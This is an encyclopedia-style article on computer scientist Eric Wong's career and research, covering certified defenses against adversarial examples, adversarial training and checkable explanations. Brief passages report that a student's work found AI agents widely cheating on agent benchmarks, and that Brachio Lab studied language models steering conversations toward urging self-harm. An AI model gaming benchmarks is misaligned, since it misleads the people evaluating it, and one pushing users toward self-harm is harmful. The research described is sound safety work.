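# Eric Wong: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Pennsylvania

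## Career, research group, honors and public statements

Eric Wong is a computer scientist who works on making machine learning systems reliable. He is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he leads a research group called Brachio Lab. He earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter, who works on machine learning and optimization. He then spent two years at MIT as a postdoc with Aleksander Madry, whose group did much of the early work on training neural networks to withstand attack.

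Wong has worked on three topics, roughly in sequence. As a doctoral student, he developed ways to prove that an image classifier will keep its answer when someone tampers slightly with the image. At MIT and then at Penn, he studied how to explain a model's decisions and how to check whether those explanations are true. Since 2023 he has also worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Wong (2025) describes the question behind all this work as whether models are "actually doing what we want them to do".

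### Carnegie Mellon, 2011–2020

Wong studied at Carnegie Mellon from 2011 to 2015, earning a degree in computer science with a second major in mathematics and a minor in machine learning. According to Siebel Scholars' profile *Eric Wong*, he began working with Kolter in 2012 on the energy of molecules, designing kernels (functions that measure how alike two data points are) for data with a geometric structure. This work led to his first paper, in 2015. Siebel Scholars says the paper appeared at the AAAI conference, but Wong lists it under the ICML conference.

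Over the same years he worked at CERT, a software security program in Pittsburgh. He converted a set of secure coding rules from the POSIX standard to the newer C11, reviewed security reports on Android applications, and built a tool for finding vulnerabilities in source code. None of this involved neural networks, but security work, like his doctoral research, requires asking what an attacker could do at worst.

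He stayed on with Kolter for his PhD, from 2015 to 2020, and Kolter co-authored every paper that Wong lists through 2020. His first doctoral paper, written with Alnur Ali in 2017, was on convex programming, a branch of optimization where one can prove that a solution is the best possible. By the end of that year, Wong and Kolter had applied convex programming to neural networks and produced what Wong calls the first provable defenses against adversarial examples. He completed his thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks to adversarial examples*, in 2020, with Madry on the committee.

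### Some terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, in directions calculated from the model's weights, can make a classifier switch from the right label to an absurd one. Studying such attacks requires first specifying the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Usually, the attacker can shift each pixel by at most some amount ε, so the possible inputs for an image x are all x + δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. Other perturbation sets cover rotations, changes of weather or lighting, or a sticker somewhere on the picture.

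Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples. Each step searches the perturbation set Δ for the change δ that increases the loss most, then trains the model to give the correct label y on the altered input. Formally, it chooses weights θ to minimize the average of max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y). Because the search for the worst δ is only approximate, the model becomes more resistant to known attacks but has no guarantee against new ones. A certificate provides a guarantee for a particular x by proving that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ. It doesn't cover changes outside Δ, and the certified answer may be wrong.

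Smoothing is one way to get certificates. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. A small change to the input hardly changes the mix of random copies, so it can move only a few votes and cannot change the result if the winner is far enough ahead. The certificate holds with a stated probability if the vote is estimated from a sample, and is exact if every possible copy is counted.

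In *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, a research statement from his MIT years, Wong argues for proofs on the grounds that an attacker needs to find only one adversarial example, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Researchers had proposed one defense after another, and others had broken the great majority of them with stronger attacks. A stronger attack cannot break a certified defense, at least within the set of perturbations the certificate covers.

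### Bosch and MIT, 2019–2022

In 2019 and 2020 Wong also worked for the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, in Pittsburgh and in Renningen, Germany. There he built a virtual sensor for truck engines, a neural network that estimates how much fuel the engine injects. This problem has no attacker, but the readings that go into the network are noisy. Given a conservative estimate of how far off the physical sensors can be, one can treat the noise as a perturbation set and prove a bound on the network's error over all readings within that range. Such a certificate might interest an engineer writing a specification, who wants to know the worst case and has little use for an average. Wong, Kolter and three Bosch co-authors published the work in 2020.

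Wong then spent two years with Madry at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He continued working on certificates there, using smoothing with Hadi Salman and Saachi Jain to defend image classifiers against an attacker who covers part of the picture with a patch. But he devoted much of his attention to what he calls debugging, or finding out what is wrong with a model before it goes into use. With Shibani Santurkar and Madry, he simplified the last layer of deep networks so that a person could see which features a decision depended on. Debugging dealt with flaws that nobody had thought to specify, and he did not yet have proofs for it comparable to certificates, which had established whether an output could change.

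In the same research statement, Wong laid out a future research program called the "reliability stack": diagnose the problem, specify the changes a system must withstand, verify that it withstands them, and train it until it does. He also wanted to work with experts in other fields on what they need from a model, and to design models from the start so that people can debug them. He went on to do much of this. His later work on jailbreaks is the large exception, since jailbreaks do not appear in the plan. He discussed language models there mainly as another kind of system with hidden biases.

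### Penn and Brachio Lab

Wong announced in May 2022 that he would join Penn that fall. In an interview during his first semester, he told Penn CIS, the computer science department, that the ASSET Center had drawn him there. He is a member of the center, which is part of the engineering school and focuses on safe, explainable and trustworthy AI. He also said he hoped to find collaborators in medicine, security, autonomous driving and energy, so that real problems would guide the methods. Penn Engineering's faculty page *Eric Wong* still listed him as an assistant professor in July 2026.

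Brachio Lab says on its blog that it studies "how and why machine learning fails" and how to debug and repair models. In May 2025 Wong listed nine PhD students, about half of them with a second adviser.

| PhD student | Co-adviser in Wong's list | Start with Wong | Expected finish, as of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreya Havaldar | Lyle Ungar | Spring 2023 | Spring 2026 |
| Weiqiu You | none | Spring 2023 | Spring 2026 |
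| Anton Xue | Rajeev Alur | Summer 2023 | Spring 2025 |
| Helen Jin | none | Fall 2023 | Summer 2026 |
| Chaehyeon Kim | none | Fall 2023 | Spring 2028 |
| Adam Stein | Mayur Naik | Spring 2024 | Spring 2026 |
| Davis Brown | Hamed Hassani | Fall 2024 | Spring 2029 |
| Cassandra Goldberg | none | Fall 2024 | Spring 2029 |
| Vitoria Guardieiro | none | Fall 2024 | Spring 2029 |

Penn CIS also counts Guardieiro among Alur's students, so that may be a fifth shared supervision.

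Xue has graduated and is now a postdoc at the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas at Austin. Xue lists two further preprints with Wong, including one on a bias that arises in explanations when a tool deletes parts of the input. You (2024) expected to graduate in December 2025. In March 2026, the Computational Social Listening Lab's page *Shreya Havaldar* still listed Havaldar as a fifth-year student researching cultural bias in language models. MIT's Rising Stars program for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science had selected her in 2025 (Rising Stars in EECS, *Shreya Havaldar*). Stein was a fifth-year student in July 2026, according to Penn Engineering, and had moved on to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. His recent work searches agents' logs for safety violations and has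 found widespread cheating on popular agent benchmarks.

The co-advisers are a fair guide to the sources of Wong's ideas at Penn. Alur, who won the 2024 Knuth Prize in theoretical computer science, works on program verification, and Wong worked with him and Xue to extend certificates to explanations. Naik works on programming languages, and his papers with Wong mostly combine neural networks with logical rules or ordinary code. Ungar's papers with Wong compare writing styles across languages and cultures. Hassani, George Pappas and their students Alexander Robey and Patrick Chao worked with Wong on the jailbreak research, including SmoothLLM, which applies smoothing to prompts. Outside computer science, Wong works with the surgeon Daniel Hashimoto, the cosmologist Bhuvnesh Jain and others on explanations in terms that specialists in those fields recognize. Wong has not regularly written papers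 with Kolter or Madry since the move. The last paper with Kolter in Wong's list dates from 2022, and the last with Madry from 2023.

### Teaching and workshops

His first course at Penn, in fall 2022, was *Debugging Data and Models*, a seminar for 25 students. The opening slides, hosted by Penn CIS, divide the subject into failure modes (biases, shifts in the data, adversarial changes), debugging tools (explanation, verification) and repair (robust training, changes to the data or the model). They list "How to fix your model" among the topics the course would not cover, though students could try it as a project.

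Since 2023 he has taught the department's main graduate machine learning course, the first time with Surbhi Goel, a theorist and co-author of his. He rewrote the programming assignments and added a unit on learning theory. The course had 128 students the first year and 150 the next. He also created *Mathematics of Machine Learning* for undergraduates who want to go into research and, in 2025, a special topics course on using language models to speed up research.

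Wong helped organize six workshops at the main machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2024. Most were on adversarial machine learning, including three in the series *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Since 2023 he has run a weekly seminar at Penn, with about 18 attendees, for people in machine learning and formal methods, the study of how to prove that software meets its specification. He has served as an area chair, overseeing the review of submissions, for ICML, NeurIPS and COLM.

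### Honors and grants

| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Best defense paper, for the first paper on provable defenses | Machine Learning and Security workshop at NeurIPS |
| 2020 | Siebel Scholar | Siebel Scholars |
| 2020 | Dissertation award, honorable mention | School of Computer Science, Carnegie Mellon |
| 2023 | Area chair award, for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | IJCNLP-AACL conference |
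| 2024 | Amazon Research Award, $70,000 plus $50,000 of computing | Amazon |
| 2024 or 2025 | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, $450,000 | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2025 | CAREER award, $675,000 | National Science Foundation |

Schmidt Sciences' profile *Eric Wong* lists him as a 2024 fellow, whereas Wong dates the award to 2025. Neither explains the difference. The funding started on 1 June 2025, so the most likely explanation is that the foundation uses the year of its selection round and Wong uses the year of the grant.

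The last two awards in the table fund different parts of his work. The CAREER award, a five-year grant for junior faculty, supports his research on certified explanations. The two-year AI2050 fellowship supports *Towards Robust Generative AI with Adaptive Risk Evaluations*, a project on testing generative AI for risks.

He is also an investigator on three much larger team grants: $6.85 million from ARPA-H, the US agency for high-risk health research, for AI that helps doctors choose treatments; $5.9 million from DARPA, the defense research agency, for AI that evaluates research claims; and $4 million from IARPA, the intelligence research agency, for a project on trustworthy generated information. These sums are presumably for the whole teams, since each grant has at least six other investigators. He and Hashimoto also have a $100,000 grant for surgical AI assistants that show their reasons.

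### Public statements on AI risk

Wong's public remarks about risk are mostly about failures in systems that people already use. None of the statements below takes a position on human extinction or a pause in AI development.

Wong made his starkest public statement in a fall 2022 interview with Penn CIS, during his first months at Penn. He said that, with companies developing and deploying AI so quickly, it was "only a matter of time" until a "perfect storm" led to "a catastrophic accident for a deployed AI system". He did not name a system or a date. The phrase "perfect storm" suggests a combination of faults, none of which would be catastrophic alone. He proposed a modest remedy, which was to teach students to break AI systems and to examine their own critically before releasing them. The department's examples in the same piece were a self-driving car that crashes and an algorithm that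 discriminates, both much less severe than what many people now mean by an AI catastrophe.

Wong expresses the same outlook in his research statement. He points to automotive vision that fails in bad weather, diagnostic models that lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital, and power grids that become unstable under storms or malicious interference. He criticizes the field for traditionally measuring progress on fixed test sets drawn from the same kind of data as the training set. He considers a system reliable if it has guarantees, lets people spot problems early, and gets worse gradually when conditions change.

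Deliberate misuse by ordinary users first appears as a concern in the work on language models. Schmidt Sciences describes the AI2050 project as a response to generative AI that has helped people extort and harass victims, and that can reveal personal data. The project aims to prevent misuse and to "hold generative AI accountable to governmental regulations". That phrase, which is the funder's, is the closest any of these texts comes to discussing regulation. Schmidt Sciences assumes that rules exist and calls for technical ways to check compliance, but does not say in the profile which rules would be good.

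In 2025 Jimmy O'Hara of Penn Today, the university's news site, reported on a Brachio Lab project about whether language models engage in cyberbullying. Wong's comments also appear in the engineering school's version, by Scheffler (2025), *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cyberbullying Behavior*. The great benefit of these models is that anyone can use them, which Wong called "the thing that worries me". He described conversations that gradually turn dark until the model tells the user to self-harm. He argued that researchers have to profile models one at a time because each has its own strengths and weaknesses.

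According to the Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn lab researches AI cyberbullying capabilities* (2025), Brown developed what the lab calls evaluator agents, language models that question another language model, study its answers and build a profile of its faults. The agent updates this profile as it sees more, which a fixed list of test questions cannot do. Jin, who led the cyberbullying study, tested the agents with user profiles built from census attributes such as occupation and socioeconomic status, and looked at how the models' responses varied with them. She told Penn Today that measuring and reducing this behavior could "really save people's lives".

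The lab found that some models have weaknesses in reasoning that can lead to bullying, a less obvious cause than bad training data or weak safety training. The newspaper did not name the models, report how common the problem was, or explain how the researchers traced the bullying to reasoning. The lab next asked whether people from different cultures would see the same reply as bullying.

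## Proofs that an image classifier resists tampered inputs

Certifying an image means proving that no change in the perturbation set alters the classifier's prediction. There are infinitely many such changes, so they can't be tested one by one. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) instead computed a region certain to contain every output the attacker can cause, and checked the whole region at once. The region is larger than necessary, so some safe images fail the check. But the check takes little enough computation to run during training, which accounts for most of the method's success.

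### Why the exact set is hard to search

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The "adversarial polytope" is the set of all score vectors that an attacker can produce by shifting each pixel of an image by at most ε. If the true class has the highest score everywhere in this set, no such shift can make the classifier mislabel the image.

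These networks alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums and are easy to reason about, with ReLU units. Each ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The kink at zero makes these networks hard to verify. An exact solver can treat the two sides of the kink as separate cases, but if 50 units could each fall on either side, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. The set of reachable outputs is also non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two reachable outputs may pass through unreachable ones. A search that follows the gradient can therefore stop at a point that isn't the worst one.

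### Replacing each unit with a triangle

If a unit's input is known to lie between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, the output equals the input when both bounds are positive and is zero when both are negative. When the range spans zero, Wong and Kolter approximate the unit by allowing any input-output pair in the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region containing the true curve.

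If a unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, the top edge of the triangle runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). Its slope is 3/4, so the output may lie anywhere between max(0, x) and 0.75(x + 1).

| Input x | True output | Highest output in the triangle | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The slack is greatest at x = 0, where a real unit outputs 0 and the relaxed one can output as much as 0.75. If the input range were ten times narrower, from −0.1 to 0.3, the greatest slack would be only 0.075. Small perturbations are much easier to certify than large ones because a larger ε widens the input range at every unit, and the fictitious outputs of one layer feed into the next.

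The triangles make every constraint linear, so finding the worst case becomes a linear program, a well-understood type of optimization problem. The program minimizes the true class's score minus a rival's score over the enlarged region. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the image is certified. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because it may come from an output that no real image produces. In a toy example from a tutorial by locuslab, Kolter's research group, the linear program certifies eight of twelve points in a plane. Three of the other four are open to attack, while the last is visibly safe and fails only because the region was enlarged.

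### Bounding the program through its dual

Solving a linear program for every image and every rival class would take far too long, since the program has as many variables as the network has units. But every linear program has a dual, a second program whose value at any point satisfying its constraints is a lower bound on the minimum of the original. It is therefore enough to evaluate the dual at a convenient point, without solving either program. A poorly chosen point gives a weaker certificate, but the certificate is still valid.

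Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has the form of the original network run backwards, much like backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

1. Start at the output with −1 for the true class and +1 for the rival.
2. Move back through each linear layer by multiplying by its transposed weights. Call the value that arrives at a unit ν̂.
3. At each ReLU, multiply ν̂ by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ) if its range spans zero. In the example above, that factor is 0.75. Call the result ν.
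4. On reaching the input, compute the bound

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓⱼ max(0, νⱼ)

The bᵢ are the layers' constant terms, and the last sum runs over the units whose range spans zero. The first two terms give the true class's lead on the untouched image, as computed by a linear stand-in for the network. The third subtracts the most an attacker can gain by shifting every pixel by ε in the worst direction. The fourth subtracts a penalty for the triangles, because each ℓ in it is negative. If raising the example unit's output by 1 lowers the true class's lead by 1, then ν̂ = 1 and ν = 0.75, and the penalty is 0.75, which equals the slack at x = 0.

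The method computes the ranges one layer at a time. In the first layer, each unit's input can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For each later layer, the method applies the same dual bound to the part of the network already covered. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input pixel and another for every unit whose range spans zero.

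### From bound to training loss

Ordinary training feeds the class scores into a loss function and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Wong and Kolter replaced the scores with the worst-case leads, using −J for each rival class. They proved that the resulting loss is at least as large as the loss any attack in the perturbation set could cause. Because J consists of differentiable operations, standard software can minimize this loss, and training finds weights for which the triangles add little slack.

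The bound is useless without such training. The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.1. The attack in the table, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and moves back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it.

| MNIST, pixel change up to 0.1 | Ordinary training | Certified training |
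|---|---|---|
| Error on untouched images | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| Error under the PGD attack | 81.68% | 4.11% |
| Certified error | 100% | 5.82% |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as "less than 5.8%", which is slightly too low. The certified network's true worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%, so the bound overstates it by at most 1.71 percentage points. Results were worse on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset with pictures of clothing instead of digits. The certified error there was 34.53%, and the error on untouched images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%. Training the MNIST network took five hours on one graphics card and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

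### Scaling up

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues made three changes. First, they derived a separate dual for each type of layer, so that software could automatically assemble the dual of almost any network, including residual networks (ResNets), in which some connections skip layers.

Second, they replaced the slow sums with estimates. If one multiplies each entry of a vector by an independent random number from a Cauchy distribution and adds up the products, the typical size of the result is the sum of the vector's absolute values. The median size of a few dozen such results therefore estimates ‖ν̂₁‖₁ without computing every entry. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of units, whereas before it could grow with the square of that number. The estimate is only for training, and one can still compute the exact bound at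 test time.

The third change was the cascade, a sequence of networks, each trained on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The best results all come from cascades. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and 2/255 means two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Data and pixel change | Best single network, certified error | Same network, ordinary error | Best cascade, certified error | Same cascade, ordinary error |
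|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The best previous certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%, so this was a very large improvement. But the classifier was still too inaccurate for practical use. The best cascade misclassifies 36% of untouched CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 5% for an ordinary ResNet. Wong and colleagues explain that the penalty in the loss pushes many of the network's filters to zero, so much of its capacity goes unused. At 8/255, the size used in most work on attacks, they certified 29% of images. Adversarial training at that time kept 47% correct under the attacks then known, but without any proof.

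### Were these the first provable defenses?

Wong's curriculum vitae includes this claim, which is too strong if taken literally. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had already published guarantees in 2017, and Wong and Kolter describe that work in their paper. The earlier defense came with a proof, though it was arguably a lesser defense. It covered two-layer networks and changes measured by Euclidean distance, and its training used a stand-in for the bound instead of the bound itself.

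Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, working at the same time as Wong and Kolter, used semidefinite programming, a different kind of convex optimization. Their method was limited to two-layer networks, and their certified error on MNIST was 35%, against 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's deeper network. On two-layer networks, Wong and Kolter had lower certified error but higher ordinary error, so neither approach was clearly better. According to locuslab, neither bound proves anything about a network trained with the other, so a network has to be trained for the certificate one plans to use.

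Wong is more careful elsewhere, calling the Raghunathan work concurrent in a footnote to a research statement. The thesis, Wong (2020), *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*, describes the method as "one of the earliest approaches" and the first verified defense to go beyond two-layer, fully connected networks. This narrower claim remains true when both rivals are considered.

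### The fuel-injection sensor

The Bosch virtual sensor suits the method much better than photographs do. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), Wong, Schneider and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units because it had to fit into an engine controller. Based on measurements, they assumed noise of 1% in one physical sensor and 0.1% in another.

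With ordinary training, the network's estimate of the injected fuel was off by 6.6% on average. Random noise raised this error to 8.8%, and the worst noise an attack could find raised it to 43.9%. After certified training, the average error without noise was 10.8%, and the dual bound guaranteed an average error of at most 16.84% under any noise within the assumed limits. The network was small enough for an exact solver, which lowered the guarantee to 16.51%, barely above the 16.40% error that the attack caused.

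These are averages over 1,000 test readings, each with the noise that is worst for it, and a single reading can be off by more. In the lowest fifth of the fuel range, the guarantee only limits average error to 34.5%. Large quantities mattered more for Bosch's application, so the team also trained a version to be robust only in the top two-fifths of the range. In that part of the range, it had slightly higher error than ordinary training (3% compared with 2.7%) but a better guarantee (10.69% compared with 17.78%).

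### Training without proofs

The second half of Wong's doctoral work concerned adversarial training, which does not prove robustness but preserves more accuracy. Its main drawback was the amount of computation required, because each weight update needs a new attack, and a seven-step PGD attack adds seven gradient computations.

The oldest alternative, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction increases the loss. Researchers had dismissed it as a training method because the resulting networks failed against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that it works if the step begins at a random point in the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, starting from the untouched image gave 0% accuracy under PGD, while a random start gave 44%, or 46% with a slightly longer step. When the step was too long, accuracy fell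 back to 0%. They named this sudden failure, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack, "catastrophic overfitting".

| Training method | Minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PGD, original code | 4,966 |
| "Free" training, an earlier shortcut, original code | 674 |
| PGD with faster training techniques | 17.5 |
| "Free" with the same techniques | 17.4 |
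| One step with the same techniques | 6.3 |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one-step training reached 43% accuracy under attack at 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for "free" training.

The one-step attack accounts for only a small part of the drop in training time from days to minutes. A different network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5. The single step then cut the time by another factor of about three. Given 69 minutes, PGD with the same techniques reached 51%, better than any one-step result in the paper. The finding is still very useful for trying many ideas on a small budget.

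Wong and colleagues also ran an exact solver on a small MNIST network that they had trained with the one-step attack. The solver proved the network correct on 96.8% of test images for changes of up to 0.1, a certified error of 3.2%, and the network's error on untouched images was 0.8%. Both error rates were lower than those of the best single network from the scaling work, which used certified training and reached 3.67% and 1.08%. On a small enough problem, then, a network can be trained with little compute and verified afterwards. The solver could not handle MNIST at 0.3, or networks for any larger dataset.

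In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter then studied how long to train. They found that adversarially trained networks can get worse at resisting attacks on new data as training continues, whereas ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on new data even after they have memorized the training set. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

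TRADES, a method that people saw as a substantial advance over plain PGD training, had reported 43.4% error using a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it reached 42.3% error under the same attack. In his thesis, Wong concluded that "no algorithmic progress has been made" since the original PGD method.

Choosing the stopping point from test results would be cheating, but choosing it with 1,000 held-back training images worked nearly as well (46.9% error against 46.7%, on a smaller network). Standard remedies such as penalizing large weights or blending images did no better than stopping early. Combining early stopping with extra unlabeled images lowered the error to 40.2%. Bigger networks also did better overall, though they still got worse with long training. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural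 networks in adversarial training generalize?*, later proved that if the classes are well separated, there are large networks that fit the adversarial training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. The problem is therefore avoidable in principle, but the proof does not provide a way to find such a network.

### Wider perturbation sets

The work above concerns small changes to each pixel. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by a large amount. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) therefore measures changes by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness must move and how far. An attack limited to the equivalent of moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training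 raised accuracy under attack to 76%.

The 76% is probably too high. To keep the attack fast, Wong and colleagues only approximated the step that moves an image back into the allowed set, and *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that this approximation makes the attack "substantially suboptimal". The convex method could not supply a certificate either, because it needs a separate range for every unit, and Wong found such ranges fundamentally incompatible with the Wasserstein set. This is probably because the set limits the total change across the whole image, and separate ranges ignore that a larger change in one place leaves less for another.

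In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a classifier against three kinds of pixel change together. At each step, their attack tries all three and keeps the one that increases the loss most. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the worst of the three rose from 40.6% to 47.0%. Wong and Kolter later learned perturbation sets from data, for changes such as weather and lighting that nobody can write down as a formula. The guarantee or the training then depends on the quality of the learned set, which may leave out changes missing from the data.

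### Randomized smoothing and later work

The convex method never scaled to ImageNet, but randomized smoothing did in 2019, in work by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter, from the same group. Their version adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy of the image. If the winning class gets at least a share p > 1/2 of the votes, no change to the image of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that length is about 0.64.

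The proof treats the network as a black box, so it has no triangles and no slack that builds up from layer to layer, and it works for networks of any size. But it takes many samples per image, locuslab notes. The certified changes are also small. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, a change of length 0.64 shifts each value by less than half a brightness step, although an attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels.

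Wong continued with exact methods for a while. In 2021 he, Kolter and two co-authors built a linear programming solver for graphics cards, which Wong says gave the tightest bounds for the largest networks in formal verification. He also took up smoothing, first for images with patches and later, in SmoothLLM, for prompts. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* still described provable defenses as satisfactory on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet, but it is too old to establish where certified training stands in 2025–2026. Wong has since moved from certifying image labels to certifying explanations.

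## Explanations that can be checked

A certificate does not show why a classifier chose its answer. It would hold just as well for a network that recognized baseball players by the chain-link fence behind them. Explanations are meant to show the reason, but they are harder to evaluate because there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. Most of Wong's work on explanations therefore looks for properties that can be tested or proved.

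### A last layer small enough to read

Most of a deep classifier's layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called deep features. The last layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 deep features, so anyone who wants to know why it predicted "quill" has to examine 2,048 weights for that class alone.

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and refitted the last layer so that most of its weights are zero. They used the elastic net, a classic statistical method that minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights β:

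λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

The ‖β‖₁ term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes small weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. Existing solvers could not handle ImageNet, so the team wrote one that fits the layer across the whole range of λ in hours on a single graphics card. With it, they found accurate layers that use only 20 to 30 features per class.

A simpler approach would be to keep the original layer and look only at its largest weights. The table compares the two on ImageNet.

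| Features used | Accuracy, original layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Only the ten with the largest weights | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

Ten features account for nearly everything the sparse layer does, but they leave much of the original layer's behavior unexplained, and the network with the original layer can do almost as well without them.

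In the human study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw pictures representing five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. They guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one. Random guessing would give 33.3%. Five features make up a much larger share of a sparse layer's decision, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, predicting what a model will do is a much stricter test than asking people whether an explanation looks convincing.

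The weights are exact, but finding out what a feature responds to still requires other tools, and the pictures they produce can mislead. Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for their main illustrations because the features of ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

The method found a fault in Debiased-BERT, a comment filter trained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as a sign of abuse. The sparse layer revealed that the filter now treated them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had caught made that version classify them as harmless 74.4% of the time. The filter with its original layer misclassified the same altered comments 62.2% of the time, so the sparse layer had not created the bias.

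### Blanked-out pixels

Many explanation tools remove part of an input and record how the output changes. LIME, one of the most popular, hides many combinations of image regions and fits a simple model of how much each region matters. Researchers can delete a word from text, but most image networks need a complete rectangle of pixels, so researchers usually paint the unwanted region black.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of an image itself changes a model's prediction. When they blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 started to predict "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

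This is a serious problem for LIME. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colors, and the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with each other about as little as random ones. The usual test of an explanation, which hides the regions ranked most important and measures how quickly the prediction changes, also failed. On ResNet-50, hiding LIME's top regions changed the prediction no more than hiding random ones did, because black patches anywhere changed it.

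Vision transformers avoid the problem because they process an image as a set of patches, and some patches can be left out without being replaced. A transformer usually kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing, and LIME's explanations of it were clearly better than random ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped, but the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may behave differently from the one in use.

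### Voting over strips of an image

The same ability to ignore missing patches improved certificates against an attacker who puts a sticker on the picture. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) builds on a defense by Levine and Feizi in which the classifier receives only one vertical strip of the image at a time. On ImageNet, the strips are 19 pixels wide, one starts at each of the 224 columns, and the most common of the 224 predictions becomes the image's label.

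A sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, all 50 of their votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 100 votes. The certificate is exact because every strip votes.

The table shows results for a 32-by-32 sticker, which covers 2% of the image. PatchGuard was the best earlier defense, and ViT-B is the largest transformer the team tried.

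| Classifier | Accuracy without a sticker | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
| PatchGuard | 55.1% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| ResNet-50, 19-pixel strips | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-B, 19-pixel strips | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
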